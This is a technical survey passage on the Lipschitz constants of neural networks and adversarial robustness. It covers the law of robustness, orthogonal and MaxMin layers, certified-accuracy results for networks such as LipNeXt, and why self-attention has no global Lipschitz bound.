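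Ross and Doshi-Velez also questioned whether a successful attack always means a mistake. They showed 11 people digits that attacks had altered until the network answered with a chosen wrong digit. For MNIST digits altered by an attack that changes only a few pixels, people thought the chosen digit was the most plausible answer in 16.4% of cases for the penalised network and 2.0% for the ordinary one. So some of the perturbations that fooled the penalised network had also changed which digit people saw. The sample was small, and the differences in how reasonable the mistakes seemed to people were not statistically significant.

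Cisse and colleagues constrained the layers instead of the gradient. In their Parseval networks, an extra step after each weight update pushes the rows of every hidden layer's weight matrix towards length 1 and right angles to one another, which keeps the spectral norm near 1. Parseval networks also take a weighted average of the outputs of several layers where an ordinary residual network would add them. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under FGSM perturbations of about 1% and 2.2% of the image's ℓ2 length.

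| Network | CIFAR-10: clean, 1%, 2.2% | CIFAR-100: clean, 1%, 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6%, 76.6%, 67.2% | 79.7%, 44.6%, 34.5% |
| Right-angle constraint only | 95.8%, 78.8%, 61.4% | 81.1%, 50.0%, 33.0% |
| Both constraints | 96.3%, 81.8%, 69.1% | 80.7%, 55.4%, 41.2% |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 95.5%, 86.8%, 84.9% | 79.2%, 56.7%, 51.8% |
| Both constraints, adversarially trained | 96.1%, 86.9%, 84.5% | 80.2%, 58.9%, 39.6% |

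The constraints did not reduce clean accuracy, and networks with both were more robust to FGSM than ordinary networks. The gain shrank at the larger perturbation size, where the right-angle constraint alone made the networks less robust. At that size on CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained network also did much worse with the constraints than without them.

Cisse and colleagues reported only FGSM results, and FGSM is too weak an attack to establish whether a smaller Lipschitz constant means fewer adversarial examples. It can miss many adversarial examples that PGD finds, as it did on the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues. The perturbations were also small, with the larger size about 3/255 per pixel for an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5. Cisse and colleagues controlled the last layer only through weight decay and did not report margins, so the results don't show whether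 the ratio of margin to L improved.

Liang and Huang found no benefit from smaller layer norms. They derived exact formulas for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of convolutional layers and used them to penalise large norms during training, which slightly reduced robustness. They also found that networks from three kinds of adversarial training had layer norms about as large as those of ordinary networks, or larger. This is consistent with the bound on adversarial frequency, because the product of the layer norms can be far above the actual slope near an image, and a penalty can lower the norms without improving the ratio of margin to slope. Huster, Chiang and Chadha had already concluded in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) that the weakness lies in the methods for computing the constant, and that the constant itself may still make robust networks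 possible.

More recent training methods limit the constant much more strictly. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, both with about 45% clean accuracy. The upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants are 15.2 and 7,618.8 when inputs and outputs are measured by root-mean-square size. With 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, these correspond to ℓ2 bounds of about 0.87 and 435. On 2,000 test images, accuracy fell more gradually in the network with the smaller bound as the ℓ2 size of the adversarial perturbations grew.

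The two networks had equal clean accuracy, so this comparison is better controlled than most, though 45% is low for CIFAR-10. The constrained network was also less confident, which suggests that its margins had shrunk along with L. The 500-fold difference between the bounds therefore overstates the difference in robustness. The other network's true Lipschitz constant may also be far below its bound.

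*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) shows how much the ranking of such networks can depend on the attack. It compares six models, some of them trained with a Lipschitz penalty, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Under FGSM, the most robust model on all three datasets beyond a small perturbation budget was a penalised network that assigns each image to the class of the nearest learned prototype. Under PGD on Imagenette, a penalised network with an SVM as its last stage was usually better. Results under the Carlini and Wagner attack varied from run to run. Between two runs, the scores of two unpenalised networks rose from 0.36 to 0.46 and from 0.32 to 0.40 because of the attack's internal routines, with no change in the networks.

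## How large a network must be to fit its data smoothly

A network can be too small to have a small Lipschitz constant, whatever the training method. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit of this kind, called the law of robustness. Fitting n labels usually takes about n parameters (adjustable numbers), one for each equation. According to the law, fitting n noisy labels smoothly takes about nd, where d is the number of input values. More generally, a network with p parameters needs an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at least about

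√(nd/p).

This lower limit assumes inputs of length about 1 and labels between −1 and 1. With p = n, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about √d. If the network outputs +1 or −1 at the training inputs, the constant then certifies a radius of at most about 1/√d. In random networks, adversarial examples lie at roughly the same distance from the input. With p = nd, the lower limit falls to about 1.

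### The conditions

The law has three main conditions:

- **Noisy labels.** Let σ² be the average variance of the label once the input is known. Always predicting the average label for each input gives a mean squared error of σ². The law applies to networks whose training error is at most σ² − τ for some positive τ, which means that they have memorised some of the noise. Without noise, a small family might happen to contain a smooth function that fits perfectly.
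- **Isoperimetry.** Any function with Lipschitz constant L must take nearly the same value at almost all inputs. Precisely, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more must be at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. Typical deviations are then about L/√d. Uniform distributions on a sphere satisfy this, as do suitably scaled Gaussians, and the theorem also allows mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.
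- **Bounded weights.** The parameters may grow only polynomially with n and d, and a small change in them must change the output only slightly.

The last condition is needed because a single parameter of unlimited size can encode many different functions. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three-quarters of n random labels, even when n is exponentially large in d. Its Lipschitz constant is of order d^1.5, far below √(nd). The example needs a very contrived activation function and a parameter as large as 2^(2^d).

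### Why few parameters cannot fit noise smoothly

The proof compares how unlikely one smooth function is to match the noise with how many functions the family contains.

1. Let g(x) be the average label for x and z = y − g(x) the noise. The training error is the average of (z + g − f)². Expanding the square shows that an error below σ² − τ requires f to correlate with the noise. Apart from rare accidents of sampling, the average of f(xᵢ)zᵢ must be at least τ/4.
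2. Take one function f, chosen before anyone draws the data. By isoperimetry, f(xᵢ) stays within about L/√d of its mean, so the average of f(xᵢ)zᵢ is typically no larger than about L/√(nd). The probability that it reaches τ/4 is about exp(−τ²nd/L²), if constants in the exponent are ignored.
3. For N functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times as large. A fit is therefore unlikely unless log N is at least about τ²nd/L².
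4. A network family contains infinitely many functions, but a fine grid of parameter values represents them all. If some network with constant L fits, a nearby network on the grid fits almost as well. With m values per parameter, the grid has mᵖ points, so log N = p log m. Solving for L gives the law, up to a logarithmic factor.

The factor d comes from isoperimetry. Without it, the second step would use only the fact that the outputs lie between −1 and 1, and would give a probability of about exp(−τ²n). *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that isoperimetry improves on this when L is below √(d/c).

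Suppose a network f fits random labels of ±1 exactly, with n = 60,000, d = 784, c = 1 and L = 5. The mean of f is at least 1 away from at least one of the labels, and by isoperimetry, f takes that value at a random input with probability at most 3 in 10 million. About 30,000 inputs have that label, so the probability that a given f fits them all is at most about 10^(−195,000). If each parameter has 1,000 distinguishable values, p parameters give 10^(3p) functions, so the network needs at least 65,000 parameters for any of these functions to be likely to fit. The formula nd/L² gives 1.9 million. Most of this difference comes from the logarithm and constants that the short form of the law omits.

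The law cannot be improved much, because a simple ReLU network comes close to the limit. For random inputs xᵢ on a sphere, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, give the function

f(x) = Σ 10yᵢ max(0, xᵢ·x − 0.9).

If n is at most polynomial in d, the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, so each unit responds to one training input and the points close to it. With about nd parameters, the network fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of 10 on the sphere. Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks of intermediate size by first projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions.

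### Two-layer networks

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj that a two-layer network fitting random labels with k hidden units has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k), however large its weights are. Such a network has about kd parameters, so this bound agrees with √(nd/p). About n/d hidden units are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs about n, or one per training example.

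They tested this by training networks on random data and recording the longest gradient at randomly drawn points. As d grew, the longest gradient stayed roughly constant in networks with n units but grew in proportion to √d in networks with 10n/d units. They proved the conjecture when n is about as large as d, and proved weaker versions for other cases. The 2021 theorem covers two-layer networks with bounded weights.

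*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the weights for ReLUs and other piecewise-linear units, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. A grid over unlimited weights would have infinitely many points, but very different weights can describe the same function. For example, 1,000,001·max(0, x) − 1,000,000·max(0, x) is just max(0, x). Shmalo therefore merges all units that switch on the same hyperplane. The remaining kinks cannot cancel one another, because near a typical point of one hyperplane all the other units are affine. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L at a kink, so the merged weights are bounded and a finite grid is enough.

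The bound therefore depends on the number of hyperplanes where the function bends, so adding redundant units doesn't change it. The argument does not work for smooth activation functions, for which the general conjecture remains open.

For networks with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke's bound weakens to about √(nd/(Dp)). The factor D practically disappears if the product of the layers' spectral norms grows only polynomially. If most of the weights are zero, only the nonzero ones count toward p, up to a logarithmic factor. A small network distilled from a large one is therefore still subject to the bound.

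### Counting parameters for MNIST and ImageNet

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke considered this too high because digits do not vary freely in 784 directions. Published estimates put the effective dimension of MNIST slightly above 10, but a tightly concentrated set of images can behave as if it had more dimensions, so they allowed a range from 15 to 150. Multiplying this range by the number of images gives about 1 million to 10 million parameters.

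They compared this range with the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. The ordinary rule of one parameter per example predicts only tens of thousands. The law's estimate is closer, although the jump occurred at a fifth of its lowest value.

ImageNet has about 14 million images with 200,000 input values each. Bubeck and Sellke took the effective dimension to be a couple of orders of magnitude lower than 200,000 and estimated that a network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters to fit the data smoothly. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 100 million to 1 billion parameters at the time, so Bubeck and Sellke raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist simply because the networks were too small.

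They called these comparisons highly speculative. MNIST labels contain little real noise, so they used the error rate of good ordinary models, a few per cent, as a substitute for the noise level. The experiments also used ℓ∞ attacks and measured accuracy on test images, whereas the law concerns ℓ2 Lipschitz constants and training error.

The constants in the proof are a further obstacle. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proves a version in which every constant is explicit, with the lower bound

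(τ/512)·√(nd/(cQ)),

where Q is at least 3.8 times the number of parameters. With τ = c = 1 and all 784 pixels, this bound exceeds 1 for MNIST only if the network has fewer than about 50 parameters. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, and the true threshold may be far higher. But the predictions for real networks rest on the form of the law, with its constants set to 1, and not on what anyone has proved for networks of that size.

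### Data without isoperimetry

Nobody knows whether real images satisfy isoperimetry, so several results replace it with weaker assumptions. Under one of these, a Poincaré inequality, Bubeck and Sellke's argument gives a lower bound of order n√d/p on the Lipschitz constant, so a smooth fit needs at least about n√d parameters instead of nd.

Peter recovers the original rate, √(nd/p), when the probability of large deviations falls exponentially, more slowly than for a Gaussian. In this case, the theorem applies only if Q is at most 61n. It shows that networks with about as many parameters as training examples cannot be smooth in high dimensions, but it does not cover networks with close to nd parameters. Peter proves that some such restriction is unavoidable.

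Peter's other extensions keep the isoperimetry assumption but relax others. For mixtures, the average of the components' constants c can replace the largest one. The training inputs may also depend on one another, as successive states of a Markov chain do. For a network with K outputs, the bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole output vector is weaker by a factor of √K, unless the noise is independent of the input.

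*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), by Wu, Huang and Zhang, drops isoperimetry and assumes only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. The bound becomes √(n/p), without the factor √d, so it gives no reason to use many more parameters than examples. The paper also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. With n = 60,000, n^(1/d) is 3.0 for d = 10 but only 1.01 for d = 784.

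### Size is not enough

Networks larger than the law requires can still be fragile. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023) studies random-features models, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the last. With many activation functions, these models remain sensitive to perturbations at any size. According to Peter's summary of the same work, a different simplified model, the neural tangent kernel with an even activation function, becomes robust once p reaches about nd.

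Training may also fail to find a smooth solution even when the network is large enough to represent one. Its implicit bias towards small weights can produce a fragile network at any width, and measured Lipschitz constants do not consistently fall as networks get wider.

The law applies only to networks that memorise noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

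Even when a network memorises noise, a large global Lipschitz constant does not determine how often attacks succeed, because the steepest slopes may lie where almost no new inputs fall. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient, so their lower bound applies only to the steepest slope.

*The Price of Robustness* instead bounds the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a classifier that fits n examples and comes from a finite family of eᵖ classifiers, with p at least n, this distance is at most of order p/(n√d). A distance of order 1 therefore requires a p of about n√d, or 1.7 million for MNIST's full 784 pixels. This is still only a necessary condition, but it concerns pointwise robustness directly.

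### Error under attack on new inputs

Bubeck and Sellke left open how training error, the Lipschitz constant and adversarial error on new inputs are related. In February 2026, Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues claimed in *Does Order Matter* to have solved this problem.

Their argument starts from a network with Lipschitz constant L and a training error of at most σ² − τ. An attack with budget ε can raise the training error by at most 2Lεσ + L²ε². On new inputs, the error is at least σ² even without an attack, because nothing can predict fresh noise. The gap between test and training error under attack is therefore at least

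τ − 2Lεσ − L²ε².

Such a gap can arise only if the functions with constant L are flexible enough to fit noise. The worst error within the attack budget occurs where f is largest or smallest, and the functions that map each input to these local maxima and minima also have a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Allowing attacks therefore makes the family of functions more flexible by at most a constant factor. Mandal and colleagues conclude that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), as Wu, Huang and Zhang had found without attacks.

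This result is too limited to settle the question. It does not include the number of parameters, so it cannot show whether larger networks have lower error under attack. The lower bound on the gap is also positive only when L is small, which means below 4.9 for σ = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

Mandal and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, using ten widths, from about 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters, and ten training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 images. They estimated each network's Lipschitz constant from the largest ratio of output difference to input distance over all pairs of training images. The best fit was

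L ∝ n^0.16 · p^0.03.

The law's formula has exponents of 0.5 and −0.5, while n^(1/d) with d = 10 has exponents of 0.1 and 0. They concluded that the results were closer to n^(1/d), though the fit explained only 31% of the variation.

These experiments do not refute the law, which sets a minimum steepness and allows larger networks to be steeper than necessary. The networks were also trained with a different loss, on labels with hardly any noise. Much of the growth with n may come from how the Lipschitz constant was estimated. Mandal and colleagues limited the outputs to between −1 and 1, so once a network separates the classes confidently, the largest ratio is about 2 divided by the distance between the closest pair of images from different classes, which does not depend on the network. For random points in d dimensions, the distance between the closest pair shrinks roughly as n^(−2/d), so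 for d = 10 the estimate would grow as n^0.2 at any network size.

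## Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

A large network can be smooth, but ordinary training does not encourage smoothness. Limiting the Lipschitz constant throughout training gives the finished network a known bound on that constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that one pass through the network then gives the margin, and dividing the margin by the bound gives a certified radius with almost no extra computation. This helps only if the margins stay large while the constant stays small.

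### Shrinking the singular values

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Methods for limiting the norm differ in which singular values they change. The table shows how each method changes a matrix with singular values 4, 1 and 0.5 when the target norm is 1.

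| Method | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, one step of 1% | multiply all by 0.99 | 3.96, 0.99, 0.495 |
| Spectral weight decay, one step of 1% | multiply the largest by 0.99 | 3.96, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | divide all by the largest | 1, 0.25, 0.125 |
| Capping | lower every value above 1 to 1 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Orthogonalisation | set all to 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Spectral normalisation guarantees the bound but also shrinks singular values that were already within the limit. Capping only the values above the limit avoids this, but computing singular values at every training step is slow. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) approximate the cap with a polynomial. The matrix WWᵀW has the same directions as W and the cubes of its singular values, so replacing W by W − αWWᵀW turns each singular value σ into σ − ασ³. A second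 step adds the cubic term instead of subtracting it, which restores most of what the small values lost. With α = 0.1, the two steps reduce a singular value of 2 to 1.37 and a value of 1 to 0.97, and hardly change a value of 0.1.

The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, also affects the Lipschitz constant. Each update from Muon, a recent optimiser, has a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. If weight decay also multiplies the weight matrix by 1 − λη at each step, a matrix with spectral norm w has a norm of at most w(1 − λη) + η after the step. This exceeds w only when w is below 1/λ, so the norm cannot grow past 1/λ. The standard optimiser, AdamW, gives no such guarantee because it does not limit the spectral norm of its updates in this way. In 2,400 training runs on CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare's text, Newhouse and colleagues found that Muon consistently reached a lower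 loss with a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW.

Penalising the norms helps only up to a point, though. Huster and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of its layer norms. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but it lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. Adding layers helped little. The certificates were about as weak on the training digits as on new ones, so the network was underfitting.

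### Training on the certified margin

A penalty on the norms does not enlarge the margins, so some methods build the certificate into the loss. Tsuzuku and colleagues did this in 2018 by enforcing a margin during training that depended on an approximate upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, according to *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018).

Anil and colleagues instead fixed the constant K in the ℓ∞ norm and minimised a hinge loss,

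Σ max(0, κ − (z_c − zⱼ)), summed over the wrong classes j,

where z_c is the logit of the correct class. The loss is zero only when the correct class leads every other by at least κ. A perturbation of size ε can change the difference between two logits by up to 2Kε, so such an image has a certified radius of at least κ/(2K). They used K = 1,000 with κ = 100 or 300, which gives 0.05 or 0.15. (Their printed condition for robustness, a margin above Kε/2, is too lenient by a factor of four. With the logits Kx and −Kx, the margin at x is 2Kx and the label changes at distance x, as the 2Kε rule predicts.)

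Training of this kind weakens Hein and Andriushchenko's objection that a global constant is too coarse, because the training can remove steep regions that make the constant large but lie far from any image. Leino credits a 2021 paper by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson with showing that, after such training, certificates from the global constant can be as powerful as those from local constants (*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, 2023).

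### Layers that cannot stretch anything

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so does the product bound, and no penalty is needed. An orthogonal matrix Q, for which QᵀQ = I, is the standard choice, because

‖Qx − Qy‖² = (x − y)ᵀQᵀQ(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

An orthogonal matrix preserves all distances. Because it scales every direction equally, it also removes the mismatch between neighbouring layers that usually makes the product bound too large.

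Gradient descent would not keep a matrix orthogonal, so designers let it adjust an unrestricted matrix W and compute Q from W. The Cayley transform, as Luo and colleagues give it, takes two steps:

B = W − Wᵀ, Q = (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹.

The first step makes Bᵀ = −B. It follows that xᵀBx = 0 for every x, so xᵀ(I − ½B)x = ‖x‖², and the inverse always exists. Transposing Q swaps the signs:

QᵀQ = (I + ½B)⁻¹(I − ½B)(I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹.

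The two middle factors commute. Once they change places, each meets its own inverse and the product is I.

For example, if W has the rows (3, 0) and (1, 7), then B has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and Q has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53°. The layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 whatever the values in W. This construction can produce every orthogonal matrix except those with an eigenvalue of −1.

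Anil and colleagues used Björck orthonormalisation, which repeats the step W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each step turns a singular value σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. About 15 steps usually give a close approximation to an orthonormal matrix, but two or three per pass are enough during training. The extra weight update in Parseval networks is one step of the same method.

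Some residual layers, which add a correction to their own input, also have a constant of at most 1 without being orthogonal. One design computes

x − 2Wᵀ max(0, Wx) / ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. Within a linear region its slope is I − 2WᵀDW/‖W‖², where D has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each other. The eigenvalues of WᵀDW/‖W‖² lie between 0 and 1, so those of the slope lie between −1 and 1.

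*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removes the conversion from W to Q, which requires a lot of computation in large models. Its optimiser updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small matrix with Δᵀ = −Δ. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, so the updated matrix stays orthogonal. When Δ is small enough, I + Δ + ½Δ² approximates exp(Δ) well enough. Once per pass through the training data, the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

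They also replaced convolutions with shifts. They proved that a filter acting on one channel, with the picture's edges joined, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero entry of 1 or −1, so it only shifts the picture and perhaps reverses its sign. (This holds for small filters. On a picture four pixels wide, the filter (−½, ½, ½, ½) also preserves every distance.) LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

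### Why ReLUs are a poor fit

If every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, no layer can increase the gradient's norm during backpropagation. The network can therefore have a slope of 1 at an input only if every layer preserves the gradient's norm there. A ReLU layer sets the gradient's entries to zero at all inactive units, so it preserves the norm only if those entries were already zero.

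Anil and colleagues proved a limit on networks with one output whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose activation functions act on each unit separately, never decrease and have a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. Networks of this kind therefore cannot compute even |x|, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The usual ReLU formula, |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), has two layers with a spectral norm of √2 each. The product of these norms is 2, but the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1, so the radius certified using the product is half of what the true constant would give.

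Huster and colleagues had proved a related limit for matrices measured in the ℓ∞ norm. It bounds a sum taken along a line through the input space, which adds the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope to the absolute slopes at the two ends. For a ReLU network whose layer norms multiply to k, this sum is at most 2k when distance along the line is also measured in the ℓ∞ norm. For |x| the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so k must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and m corners has a sum of 2m + 2, so k must be at least m + 1 however many layers the network has, although the zigzag's true Lipschitz constant is still 1. Huster and colleagues extended the limit to the ℓ2 norm by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm, but the column (1, 1) is a counterexample, with a spectral norm of √2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. The ℓ2 limit should therefore rest on the theorem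 of Anil and colleagues.

ReLU networks with a limited Lipschitz constant give up some non-linearity to keep their slopes steep. When Anil and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with a permitted constant of 10, the slopes of the ReLU network at the training digits reached only about 8. Under the tightest limits, about a tenth of the units were active for every digit and so acted as linear units.

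Their remedy is to sort units instead of switching them off. The MaxMin activation takes the units in pairs and replaces (a, b) by (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Its slope in any region is a permutation, which moves the gradient's entries around without changing its length. The function |x| then needs only layers of norm 1:

1. The first layer computes (x, −x)/√2.
2. Sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

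Anil and colleagues proved that networks that sort their activations can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded set, provided that the layers after the first have an ℓ∞ norm of 1. They left open whether the same holds for spectral norms. They also trained three-layer networks with 128-dimensional inputs to reproduce cones of slope 1, using an objective with a maximum of 1. Networks with ReLUs reached 0.51, those with MaxMin 0.87, and those that sorted the whole layer 1.00. With seven layers, the ReLU networks reached only 0.60.

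The limit applies to ReLUs in plain layered networks. In the residual layer above, let W be the row (−1, 1). If b is greater than a, the layer's one unit is active and the layer turns (a, b) into (b, a). Otherwise it leaves the pair unchanged, so the layer computes MaxMin. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that a class of such residual networks, with ReLUs and a Lipschitz constant of 1, can approximate every real-valued function with the same constant.

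### Flat pieces and round corners

MaxMin networks are still piecewise linear, and Leino argues that this limits their certificates even when the Lipschitz constant is known exactly. A certificate for a budget ε covers the points where the margin is at least ε times the constant. In a piecewise-linear network, the edge of this set consists of flat pieces. But if the decision boundary has a corner, the points exactly ε from the boundary form a curve around that corner, which flat pieces cannot match exactly.

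His example has two inputs and the score max(x₁, x₂), whose sign gives the label. The score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the decision boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. At (0.8, 0.8), the certified radius is 0.8, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, at a distance of 1.13. The point is therefore robust to perturbations of size up to 1, but this method can't certify it at that size.

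The gap between the certified radius and the true distance to the decision boundary widens with the number of inputs. If the score is the largest of d inputs, the point with every input equal to a has a certified radius of a and a true distance of a√d. Leino shows that no point in the cube of width ε next to a corner of the decision boundary gets a certificate. The share of the cube that lies within ε of the corner is 79% for d = 2 and 0.25% for d = 10.

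More units can help by rounding off the level curves. A MaxMin network with two hidden units can represent the example's ideal boundary, but in Leino's experiment, certifying nearly all the data took 200 units. Smaller networks blunted the corner instead, which reduces accuracy. But extra units round the curves only where this helps certify training images, so new images near other corners may get no certificate.

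Leino also proved that the limitation does not come from the Lipschitz method itself. With two classes, the signed distance to the decision boundary has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its absolute value at each point is the largest radius that any method could certify. Piecewise-linear networks cannot reproduce this function's curves exactly, so he recommends developing smooth activation functions that also preserve gradients. These two aims conflict somewhat, because a smooth activation that returns as many values as it receives and preserves the length of every gradient is a rigid motion, which adds no non-linearity. A practical design would have to relax one property slightly.

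Nobody knows how many images lie near sharp corners of high dimension, and we cannot find out from a toy problem with two inputs. The activation in LipNeXt is also piecewise linear. It takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the units and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Hu and colleagues compared LipNeXt with earlier networks. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy in the ℓ2 norm. The smallest budget, 36/255, is enough to change a single colour value by 36 levels or every value by about 0.65 of a level. AOL and SLL rescale their weights using bounds that are quick to compute, instead of making the weights exactly orthogonal, and BRONet uses orthogonal convolutions.

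| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
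| BRONet, generated images added | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated images added | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The last two networks also trained on artificial pictures from a generative model, which helped more than most changes of design.

ImageNet is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for each of two ℓ2 budgets, and each cell gives clean and then certified accuracy:

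| Network | Parameters | Budget 36/255 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3%, 37.6% | not given |
| BRONet, generated images added | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

At the smaller budget, LipNeXt certifies only half a percentage point more than a BRONet that has less than a twentieth of its parameters but was trained with some extra data. The gain at the larger budget is substantial, but it is measured against LiResNet, which is a weak baseline. Size still helps, since quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy on 400 of the ImageNet classes from 22.9% to 30.0% at a budget of 1. Even 2 billion parameters is far fewer than the 10 to 100 billion that Bubeck and Sellke guessed a smooth fit to ImageNet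 would need.

A fair comparison with adversarial training needs the same perturbation budget and similar networks. *LiST* (2026) makes such a comparison on CIFAR-10 with 18-layer residual networks. The last two columns are not comparable with each other because AutoAttack used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while the certificates are for 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack, 0.5 | Certified, 36/255 |
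|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 0.3% | none |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.0% | 61.9% | none |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

The adversarially trained network resists the attack on 61.9% of pictures and the LiST network on 43.3%, at nearly the same clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network has no certificate, so a stronger attack could lower the 61.9%. Certificates can be very pessimistic. In the row for L = 128, the network withstood AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5 on a third of the pictures, but its certificates covered fewer than 1% at a much smaller budget.

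LiST chooses L automatically. After each pass through the training data, it finds the divisor T for the logits that best matches the network's confidence to held-out data, then divides L by T. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and the constraint tightens. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another. Training subtracts the offset in the last row from the correct class's logit, so that logit must exceed the others by a larger margin.

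Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, returns the majority label and certifies a radius that grows with the size of the majority. It works with any classifier, including transformers, but it needs thousands of passes per image and leaves a small chance, usually below 0.1%, that a certificate is false. Leino wrote in 2023 that it "solidly outperforms deterministic methods" in certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues chose the ImageNet budget of 1 because work on smoothing usually uses it. However, they list no smoothing results beside their own, so their comparison doesn't show whether LipNeXt now matches smoothing.

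### Transformers

Self-attention, the central operation of transformers, replaces the vector at each position in a sequence with a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. The weights depend on dot products between these vectors. Because the inputs are both averaged and used to compute the weights, the operation has no global Lipschitz constant.

Three positions with one number each are enough to show it. Let the inputs be s, t and −t, and let position 1 give each input a weight proportional to the exponential of its product with s. The output at position 1 is

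(s·e^(s²) + t·e^(st) − t·e^(−st)) / (e^(s²) + e^(st) + e^(−st)).

At s = 0, all the weights are equal and the output is 0. The output's derivative with respect to s at this point is (2t² + 1)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. A small increase in s shifts weight from −t to t, and the average moves more when these values are further apart. Since the derivative grows without limit as t increases, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every t.

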